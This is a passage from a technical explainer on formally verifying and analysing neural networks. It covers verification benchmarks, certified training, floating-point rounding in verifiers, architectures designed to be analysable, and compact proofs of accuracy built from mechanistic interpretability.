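The networks that Ladner and colleagues describe include two small vision transformers, each with about 70,000 weights and two or three layers, but no language models. The designers kept the transformers shallow and narrow and simplified one step of the calculation because this kind of network is hard to verify. Attention multiplies computed numbers by each other, so a verifier needs bounds for those products as well as for the ReLUs.

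The benchmark closest to language modelling, safeNLP, uses two classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the classifier receives 30 of them. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and found the smallest box containing the resulting numbers. A successful proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or a new wording whose numbers fall outside the box.

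Researchers have begun work on larger language models. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, about a method intended for large GPT models. A bound on one pass through such a model would still cover only its scores for the next token. To prove something about a whole answer, a verifier would have to follow every sequence of tokens the model could write, or find a property that holds at each step whatever the previous tokens.

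### Training a network for tight bounds

Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how easy they are to verify. For x from 0 to 2, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives the same outputs as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). But for the first network, simple intervals find the true range without splitting or lines. Since 1 − x lies between −1 and 1, its ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and so does the output.

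Certified training steers a network towards weights that make its output easier to bound. Ordinary training measures the network's error on each example and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Certified training calculates bounds for a whole region around each example, often with intervals because they take little compute, and reduces the largest error that the bounds allow. This penalises weights that make the intervals wide, but it also restricts what the network can learn. Many current methods therefore combine this worst-case error with the error on difficult inputs found by searching the region.

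Researchers measure the result by certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network is robust throughout a given region. A common test set is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour images in ten classes. A region of size 2/255 allows every colour value to change by up to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks that one participant had trained with recent methods and checked with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image:

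| Images and size of region | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The standard network for the smaller region has a certified accuracy 17.5 percentage points below its ordinary accuracy. At most 6.6 of those points come from images on which the verifier did not finish. For the rest, some allowed change to the image alters the network's answer. Certified training also lowers ordinary accuracy. Image classifiers trained only for accuracy have exceeded 95 per cent on CIFAR-10 for years.

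The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it isn't necessarily less robust, because certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. If all the cases the verifier didn't finish turned out to be safe, the wide network's certified accuracy would rise to 74.6 per cent, compared with at most 72.6 per cent for the standard network. The share of images on which a strong attack fails gives an upper limit on certified accuracy.

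Allowing changes of up to 8 steps lowers both accuracies sharply, though these are not the best known figures for changes this large. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) states that the best results there come from networks designed to limit how fast their output can change. Even a perfect score would cover only small changes to the colours of the tested images, not a new photograph of the same object from a different angle.

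### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers usually store numbers in floating point, which rounds them to a fixed number of significant digits. A bound proved for exact arithmetic can therefore fail when the network runs. Suppose a network computes (x + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ for x from 0.5 to 1. With exact arithmetic the output is x, so it is never below 0.5. In the common 64-bit format, the numbers near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so adding x changes nothing and the output is 0.

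The verifier can also make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact calculation is usually at least ten times slower. Their program measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error was too large. They acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them.

An attacker can exploit a verifier's rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took a trained network and searched efficiently for inputs that contradicted the robustness results of a supposedly complete verifier. For a verifier that computes only approximate bounds, they showed how to construct a network that makes it give wrong results. Someone who supplies both a network and a proof of its safety could therefore deceive a buyer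 whose verifier ignores rounding.

A verifier can account for rounding errors by widening its bounds at every step. It rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, and adds enough room for the rounding in the network's own calculation. PyRAT offers bounds that remain valid under floating-point arithmetic, but its developers claim this only for ordinary processors, not for the graphics processors that make large analyses fast. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies guarantees for networks run in floating-point arithmetic, using image classifiers with 8 to 12 hidden layers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounded result, so a guarantee must cover either every order or the one that the deployed program uses.

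Rounding also makes it harder to judge the verifiers. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it broke the property to within a small tolerance, so a tool that proved the exact property and a tool that found an approximate counterexample could both count as right. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and they ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the network's output met the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result did not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on the software that runs the network.

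Ordinary programming errors are also a risk. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one for α,β-CROWN. They normally detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some benchmark designers deliberately hide counterexamples in their benchmarks. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them, as some extensions of the Linux verifier already do. Such a checker would catch mistakes in the search, but its result would apply to the network people actually run only if it also accounted for rounding.

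## Neural networks designed to be analysed

Certified training changes a network's weights to make its outputs easier to bound, but the verifier still has to account for every ReLU. Designers can also change the operations a network performs, or restrict the weights it may have, so that more of its behaviour can be worked out directly from those weights. These changes usually lower accuracy, require a larger network or increase the computation needed for training.

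### Bilinear layers

An MLP layer is hard to analyse because every unit applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, suggested using bilinear layers instead, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. The MLPs in many language models already use a similar design called SwiGLU, which multiplies one weighted sum by a non-linear function of another. Removing that function leaves a bilinear layer.

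A unit that computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) outputs x₁² − x₂². This is a quadratic form, an expression made only of squares and products of pairs of inputs. A symmetric table of coefficients, or matrix, describes any quadratic form completely. Its diagonal holds the coefficients of the squares, here 1 and −1. The coefficient of each mixed product is split equally between two off-diagonal entries, which are 0 here because the x₁x₂ terms cancel.

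Every symmetric matrix has eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another, each with a number called its eigenvalue. We find the output by measuring how far the input extends along each eigenvector, squaring that length, multiplying the square by the eigenvalue and adding up the results. In the example, the eigenvectors are the two axes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

If x₁ and x₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, each squared length averages 1. The mean output is therefore exactly the sum of the eigenvalues, 1 + (−1) = 0, whereas an average over 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.02. The eigenvalues also bound the output between −r² and r² for any input of length at most r.

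Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this analysis to image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. For each handwritten digit, they took the matrix behind that digit's score and drew its main eigenvectors as images. Many looked like pen strokes, such as the top bar of a 5. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were large, and keeping just a handful lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. They also used the eigenvectors to design patterns from the weights alone, without running the network. Adding these patterns to images made the network misread the images, and lowered accuracy much more than adding scrambled versions did.

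In another test, a network had to classify images by whether they resembled a secret target or its negative. The target appeared as the only eigenvector with a large eigenvalue. Other researchers had already worked out the answer from an ordinary network, using the training data and a hint. The comparison is not quite fair, because Pearce and colleagues had to train a bilinear network on the task before they could analyse it.

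The bilinear model performed almost as well as the SwiGLU model. Pearce and colleagues trained language models with six layers and about 30 million weights on simple children's stories, and measured their loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. After the same number of passes over the stories, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for the SwiGLU model, so the bilinear model's probability for the correct token was typically about 1.6 per cent lower. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

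The largest model they trained from scratch had 335 million weights. They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion weights, by gradually removing the non-linear function during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further with the function left in, and the gap was still shrinking. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) states that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch, but this experiment suggests that an existing model can be converted with a modest increase in loss.

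### What is lost when layers are stacked

The output of a second bilinear layer is a quadratic form in the outputs of the first, so it is a polynomial of degree four in the original inputs. Each further layer doubles the degree. With 512 inputs, each output needs 131,328 coefficients for one layer, about 2.9 billion for two layers multiplied out, and about 10¹⁷ for three. Polynomials of degree higher than two also have no equally convenient set of eigenvectors.

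The simple rule for the mean fails too. Suppose a second layer squares the output of the example, y = x₁² − x₂². The mean of y² would be 1 if y were a standard normal variable, but y is not normal. Multiplying out gives y² = x₁⁴ − 2x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴, whose mean is 3 − 2 + 3 = 4. The calculation is still exact, but it needs averages of fourth powers, and a third layer would need eighth powers.

Keeping a separate table for each layer avoids writing out the whole polynomial. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) uses these tables to calculate some properties of the overall polynomial with far less memory. The method requires every part of the network to be a polynomial, which ordinary attention is not. Some researchers have therefore made attention bilinear as well, and the paper describes the resulting transformers as comparable to standard ones on language tasks.

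A single non-linear part is enough to make the analysis inexact. *Reading Why* (2026) describes a small text model whose whole calculation is a polynomial once certain totals in the attention step are held fixed. This makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each word contributes to the model's score, and the contributions add up to that score. Replacing the model's bilinear layers with a common non-linear function lowered accuracy only slightly, from 79 to 77 per cent, but the contributions no longer added up to the score. The typical error was 0.004 and the largest was 6.

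Pearce and colleagues kept ordinary attention in their language models and analysed one MLP layer at a time. They first identified meaningful combinations of outputs with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express activations as sums of a few features. One feature activated after words such as "not" and raised the probability of positive words when the text would otherwise continue with negative ones. Two eigenvectors predicted how strongly this feature activated, with a correlation of 0.66.

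For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on the inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44 per cent of the variation unexplained. The result also depended on how long the autoencoder was trained. When the researchers trained one 16 times as long, the average correlation on one layer rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder reproduced the activations only slightly better. Since the autoencoder learns from example texts, the features it finds may not be the ones that matter on unusual inputs.

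### Monotone networks

The output of a monotone network never falls when an input rises. A designer can guarantee this by allowing no negative weights and using non-linear functions that never decrease, such as the ReLU. Raising an input then cannot lower any weighted sum in the network.

Suppose a controller sets a braking force from a car's speed v and its closeness c to an obstacle, both scaled from 0 to 1, using the formula ReLU(2v + c − 1) + c/2. If speed ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and closeness from 0.5 to 0.9, the two lowest values give a force of 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and the two highest give 1.1 + 0.45 = 1.55. Because no weight is negative, raising either input never lowers the force, so every input in these ranges produces a force between 0.55 and 1.55, and no narrower range is correct. A thousand inputs would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of lowest and highest values, but two runs would still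 be enough. Interval propagation gives the same range, because without negative weights it never combines the lower bound of one quantity with the upper bound of another.

Ruling out negative weights severely limits a network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs, because its output can rise more and more steeply but can never level off, as a braking force should when it reaches its maximum. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) solves this with a network that takes the largest of several weighted sums in each branch, then the smallest of the branches' results. The smaller of x and 1, for instance, rises with x and then levels off. The paper proves that such networks are monotone and can approximate monotone functions in general. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) extends similar guarantees to other non-linear functions.

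A monotone network may have to be much larger than an ordinary one. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if the units are on-off thresholds. But it constructs a monotone function for which a network with only positive weights needs far more units than an unrestricted network, which can use subtraction in its intermediate steps.

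Monotonicity suits controllers and risk scores that use a few meaningful measurements. If an output should fall as an input rises, the designer can reverse that input's sign. But brightening a pixel does not consistently make a photograph more or less likely to show a cat. Words have no useful order from low to high, so the two-run method has no obvious use for a language model as a whole.

### Limiting how fast the output changes

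A Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. With a constant of 1, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most the same distance. This gives a simple proof that a classifier's answer is stable. If the highest score is 3 and the next is 1, changing the input by less than 1 cannot alter the answer, because each score moves by less than 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a proof requires only one ordinary run of the network.

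Designers usually limit each layer separately, since the constants of successive layers multiply to give a bound for the whole network. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes how a constant of 1 for every layer guarantees a constant of 1 overall. However, the product can be larger than the network's true constant. For example, the output of the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) never changes faster than its input, so its true constant is 1. Its first layer turns x into two numbers that move together, which gives a constant of √2. The subtraction also has a constant of √2, so the product is 2.

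The bound is tighter when the layers use more of the change they are permitted. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length, and a non-linear function based on the absolute value. Its networks have one to two billion weights and were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For changes of length 1, the share of images with a provably correct and stable answer was up to 8 percentage points higher than for earlier networks of this kind.

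A change of length 1 is small for a photograph. If an image has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, spreading such a change evenly moves each value by about 1/388, less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Cropping the image or replacing the background is a much larger change. Ordinary attention causes a further difficulty, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Even with a form of attention that has one, replacing one word with another can move the input a long way, so a limit on the effect of small changes would be of little help in predicting which sentences a language model treats alike.

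### Transformers with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set most of the weights in their transformers to zero to try to make it easier to find out how the networks reach their answers. They trained the transformers on Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they reduced the number kept as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

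The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that performs the task well on its own. It switched off units by fixing them at their average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss on the training data.

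The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is a single neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes. One neuron in the first MLP detects either kind of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

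A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It calculates what share of the tokens so far are opening brackets, and the model writes two closing brackets if that share is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give a share of 0.2, so the model correctly closes a nested list twice. The same two brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model would wrongly close the list only once. Gao and colleagues predicted from the model's weights that long nested lists would cause this error, and the full model made it, as did dense models of similar ability. They also predicted that extra opening brackets in a comment would make the model close a simple list twice, which it did.

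Analysing each of three circuits took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues had chosen these circuits because they looked simple. The bracket circuit's six main components also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirms the main results but presents evidence that pruned circuits sometimes perform a task differently from the full model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing units at their average is an imperfect test. They have better evidence for the bracket circuit, which they used to correctly predict errors made by the full model.

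Making a model sparser makes its circuits simpler but its text predictions worse. If the number of non-zero weights stays the same, a larger model has simpler circuits and predicts text better. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense one of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to work for the most capable models. They also reported that it was hard to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the same limit.

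In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when a single weight matters, then set the weight to zero wherever the rule did not apply. A rule passed if this preserved at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect and applying the opposite rule preserved at most 25 per cent. On new text, rules passed reliably for 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Most non-zero weights therefore had no reliable rule, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

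*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to suggest steps in mathematical proofs. Between 25 and 90 per cent of each model's weights were zero. Even the sparsest model had about 42 million nonzero weights, a far larger share than in OpenAI's sparsest models.

Another approach limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could pass on their values. The model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss. Given the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it assigned "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons alone preserved 95 per cent of that probability. Fourteen of 15 other predictions needed at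 most 50 neurons to preserve the same share. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, whereas those of Gao and colleagues have to work for every example of a task.

### Transformers that are programs

A designer can also begin with a program and calculate the weights from it. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the steps of a transformer, and *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers. For example, a program can calculate, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled transformer, attention gives equal weight to every position up to the current one and averages a number that is 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else. For the text a, x, x, b, the results are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. We can predict the output for any text from the program, provided the network stores its numbers precisely enough.

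The programmer has to know the algorithm in advance, and nobody knows one for writing a good summary or holding a conversation. Tracr's developers consider it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way. Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), they select positions outright instead of spreading their attention, and often have more layers than they need. Researchers mainly use them to test interpretability methods on networks whose workings are known. One collection for this purpose contains 121 programs written by GPT-4.

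*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) removes the need to write the program by hand by training a transformer under restrictions that let it be translated exactly into readable code. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains how this works. The list of numbers at each position is divided into slots, each holding one variable with a fixed set of possible values. Each part of the network reads particular variables and writes its result to its own slot. Training adjusts the probabilities of the options for each choice, such as which variable to read, and the finished program uses one definite option for each.

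The resulting code describes the whole model, so a proof about the code also applies to the model. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) cites a tool that translates such programs into logical formulae for an automated solver. But every variable must take one of a limited number of values, and the program grows with each part added to the network, so a large program could be exact but too long for anyone to follow. Researchers can also extract code from networks trained without these restrictions, as MIPS does. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues often recovered simple programs from small transformers that had learned to handle longer inputs than those in training.

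### A formula instead of a solver

Some networks have units whose states change continuously, which is useful when measurements arrive at irregular times. A differential equation gives each unit's rate of change, and a numerical solver usually finds later states by taking many small steps. Suppose a unit's state starts at 1 and falls at a rate equal to its current value. With time steps of 0.1, the solver multiplies the state by 0.9 ten times to get 0.349 at time 1. The exact formula, e⁻ᵗ, gives 0.368 in one calculation, and gives the state at time 100 just as quickly.

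Ramin Hasani and colleagues published a similar shortcut in 2022 for liquid time-constant networks, in which the rate of change itself depends on the input through a small neural network. The equation for these networks had no known exact solution, so they derived an approximate formula. *MTLiquid* (2026) explains that the derivation assumes the input stays constant between measurements. The resulting closed-form continuous-time network calculates its next state as s × g + (1 − s) × h, where g and h are the outputs of two small networks and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the elapsed time and a third small network. According to *Pulse-Driven Neural Architecture* (2026), this is about 20 times faster than using a solver. MTLiquid uses such networks for lightweight health monitoring, a much smaller task than modelling language.

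Developers train the three small networks inside the formula directly, so the finished system follows the formula exactly, even though the formula only approximates the original equation. But the formula covers only the time between one measurement and the next. After a thousand measurements, the program has applied it a thousand times, each time starting from the previous state. Nothing guarantees that those steps can be combined into a shorter rule, so the formula makes simulation faster but doesn't replace it. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) notes that even two continuous-time neurons can settle into a fixed state, repeat a cycle or end in one of two states depending on where they start.

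For an agent, the next measurement also depends on what the agent has just done. Suppose an agent has a single unit that moves towards its input so quickly that it has practically reached it by the next measurement. The agent outputs the unit's state x, and its surroundings return 4x(1 − x) as the next input. A simple formula gives the state within each interval, but from one measurement to the next the state follows the chaotic rule from the first section. If the surroundings returned x/2 instead, the same agent's state would settle to zero. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) therefore describes a network and the simple moving object it controls with a single matrix, and uses the matrix's eigenvalues to judge whether the network will keep the object stable.

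## Short proofs from knowing how a network works

Most networks are trained without any of the special designs above, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how they work. These explanations are usually prose and diagrams, and it can be hard to tell whether they are complete or even correct. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing an explanation by using it to prove how accurate the network is. Anyone can prove this by running the network on every possible input, but someone who knows how the network works should be able to prove nearly as much with far less computation.

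Each proof by Gross and colleagues has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program, given the weights of any network of the right type, never returns a number above that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one network, which gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measure a proof's length by the computation the program needs. A program that always returns zero gives a valid and very short proof of a useless bound, while a program that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but the longest proof. These bounds concern average accuracy over all inputs, whereas bound propagation usually covers a small region around one input.

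### Naming the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention step and no MLP. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. The transformers saw fewer than 2.5 per cent of these in training and, on average, answered 99.92 per cent of all the sequences correctly.

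The networks all work in much the same way. Each gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of 1, and then copies the numbers it attends to into its output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. In the sequence 50, 20, 7, 31, nearly all the attention goes to 50. If the two largest numbers are 31 and 30, the attention splits about 77 to 23, and the answer depends on finer details of what the network copies.

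Running the network on every sequence takes about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, arithmetic operations. The first shortcut relies only on attention taking a weighted average. If the last number is fixed at 31 and we ignore order, each number in the sequence adds a fixed amount to the lead of the correct answer, 50, over a wrong answer such as 49. This leaves out the division by total attention, which can't change which answer is ahead. The lead for (50, 20, 7, 31) is therefore the average of the leads for (50, 20, 20, 31) and (50, 7, 7, 31). If the network is right on both of those, it is also right on the original sequence.

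The program therefore checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. There are 87,360 ways to choose these three, and each choice needs a few checks. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than running the network on every sequence. The guaranteed accuracy drops to 95.3 per cent on average, because the program assumes the worst order and counts a sequence as wrong if any of the simpler sequences it depends on fails.

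A faster proof uses the fact that the network gives little attention to numbers much smaller than the largest one. If the largest number is 50, the program might treat all numbers up to 46 as a group and assume that the most harmful one is present. It counts sequences with a number between 46 and 50 as failures, even if the network gets them right. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, about 6.9 per cent of all sequences were counted as failures for this reason.

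The faster proof also takes the worst case separately for parts of the network that depend on the same number. This loosens the bound, as interval propagation did for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Gross and colleagues tightened the bound by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases, which doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

They also simplified the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The rows are almost identical, so one main pattern describes the table well, and the program only has to bound what is left over. In all, they tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the faster proof. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

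| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the much smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving the average effect | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also reduce the attention scores to a main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Also bound the leftover scores as cheaply as possible | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

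Simplifying the attention scores saves no operations at this size, but the cost would grow more slowly for larger networks.

The reduction in computation is much greater for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, some of them on sequences of 20 numbers. Running every such sequence through a network would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Checking sequences with three different numbers took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent.

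Random sampling estimated the accuracy of these networks at about 99.5 per cent, and 10,000 random sequences are enough to estimate it to within about 0.1 percentage points. The proof is much less precise, but its bound is certain. Because the proof covers particular groups of sequences, it also gives a bound if some groups become more common than they were in training. That bound could be zero if an attacker sent only sequences from groups the proof does not cover.

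### Errors that all fall the worst way

Gross and colleagues identify small errors without any known structure as the main obstacle to short proofs. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each made up of a few simple patterns and a remainder that looks like noise. In the network they studied most closely, multiplying the four remainders gives errors that differ by at most 1.85 within any row of the table. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so these errors are far too small to make the network attend to the wrong number.

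But calculating 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices in full, which the shortest proofs are meant to avoid. A shorter proof can measure each remainder separately and combine the measurements. One measure is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch any list of numbers. The four factors are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and together they give a bound of about 43. Another measure needs less computation but gives a bound of 2,732, which is more than the difference in score between 0 and 63.

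Finding the stretch factors still takes more work than the shortest proofs allow. When the computation could grow only in proportion to the number of weights, the best bound Gross and colleagues found on the error was 97. With a possible error that large, the largest number is certain to receive the most attention only if it exceeds the others by about 14, as it does in about 40 per cent of sequences. A proof that used this bound and a similar shortcut elsewhere in the network guaranteed an accuracy of 29 per cent.

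These bounds are so loose because they assume that each matrix stretches the errors from the one before in the worst possible direction. Suppose a calculation contains a hundred errors, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are like coin tosses, the total is typically about 1, but if they all agree it is 10. Proving that the total stays near 1 requires a reason why the errors mostly cancel. If the errors follow no pattern, the only way to show that they cancel may be to add them all up. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why their errors do not build up from layer to layer.

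### Addition on a circle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) met the same obstacle in networks with an MLP in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. These networks add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent each number as an angle on a circle, but had established what the MLP does only by running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

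Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve. Each of its 512 ReLU units contributes a thin rectangle, whose position is an angle φ. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the height of the rectangle is approximately

ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ),

where k sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. If φ took every value around the circle, the total area would be exactly ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)). This is largest when c is the correct answer. The network repeats the calculation for several values of k, which helps it tell the correct answer from the others.

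A real network has a limited number of rectangles at slightly uneven positions, so its total differs from the exact area. Yip and colleagues used the spacing of the rectangles and the greatest steepness of the curve to bound the difference. This calculation takes time proportional to the number of units and does not require running the network on any input. For the four values of k in their main network, the bounds on the relative error ranged from 48 to 70 per cent, while the true errors were 3 to 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that all the rectangles err in the same direction, but those that are too high partly cancel those that are too low.

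Any bound below 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures something about the MLP. But these bounds apply only to how closely the MLP approximates the area, so they don't guarantee how many sums the network gets right.

### Combining reorderings

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain guarantees of accuracy. They trained 100 one-hidden-layer networks to combine two reorderings of five objects, as in the example with the cups. Five objects have 120 reorderings, which makes 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had given different explanations of how networks do this task. One thought the networks multiply matrices that represent the reorderings, and the other thought each unit responds to a set of reorderings, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place.

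Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. In the simplest case, the network represents the objects as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each reordering rearranges those points. In an ideal network of this kind, the score of a possible answer would depend only on how it differs from the correct one. The correct answer would then lead by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs, so one run would be enough to measure that margin.

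Their program builds this ideal network from the explanation and measures the lead. For each pair, it then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is 10 and the differences can reduce it by at most 6, the real network must give the correct answer. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair.

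It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, but gave a bound of zero for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks that failed did not fit the explanation. For example, some had no unit for certain pairs of points. Among the 55 networks without such faults, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. A proof based on sets of reorderings gave a bound of zero for every network.

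### A score for explanations

Wu and colleagues were mainly interested in what the proofs reveal about the explanations, since they could find a network's accuracy by running it on every input in about two seconds. The program must return a valid bound whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation cannot make a network look more accurate than it is. If the explanation is wrong, the ideal network will usually be far from the real one and the bound will be low. The length of the proof and the tightness of the bound can therefore be used to score the explanation without anyone judging whether it sounds plausible.

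The usual way to test an explanation is to change part of a network and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. The team that proposed the explanation based on sets of reorderings had supported it with such experiments. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it.

Such experiments also do not measure how simple an explanation is. A complete list of a network's answers predicts its behaviour perfectly, but checking the list takes as long as running every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and concluded that compact proofs are promising, because they take account of many of these criteria. (Jaburi also worked on the proofs for reorderings.)

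Gross and colleagues tried to measure understanding directly by counting the values that a proof leaves unexplained. A proof that runs the network on every sequence of four numbers treats it as a table with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. Checking sequences with three different numbers leaves about 2¹⁴ values unexplained, and the faster proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³. Proofs that use more understanding are therefore shorter, but they tend to give weaker guarantees because each simplification discards some detail. Among networks with the same type of proof, those whose attention scores were closer to the assumed pattern tended to get tighter bounds.

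A tight bound from a short proof is strong evidence that an explanation is right, but a poor bound is only weak evidence that it is wrong, because the bound also depends on how well the researcher turns the explanation into a proof. In the experiment with four numbers, moving the average effect from one part to another raised the guarantee from 35 to 70 per cent without changing the explanation of how the networks work. Wu and colleagues accept that the explanation based on sets of reorderings describes real features of the networks, even though they could not prove anything useful with it.

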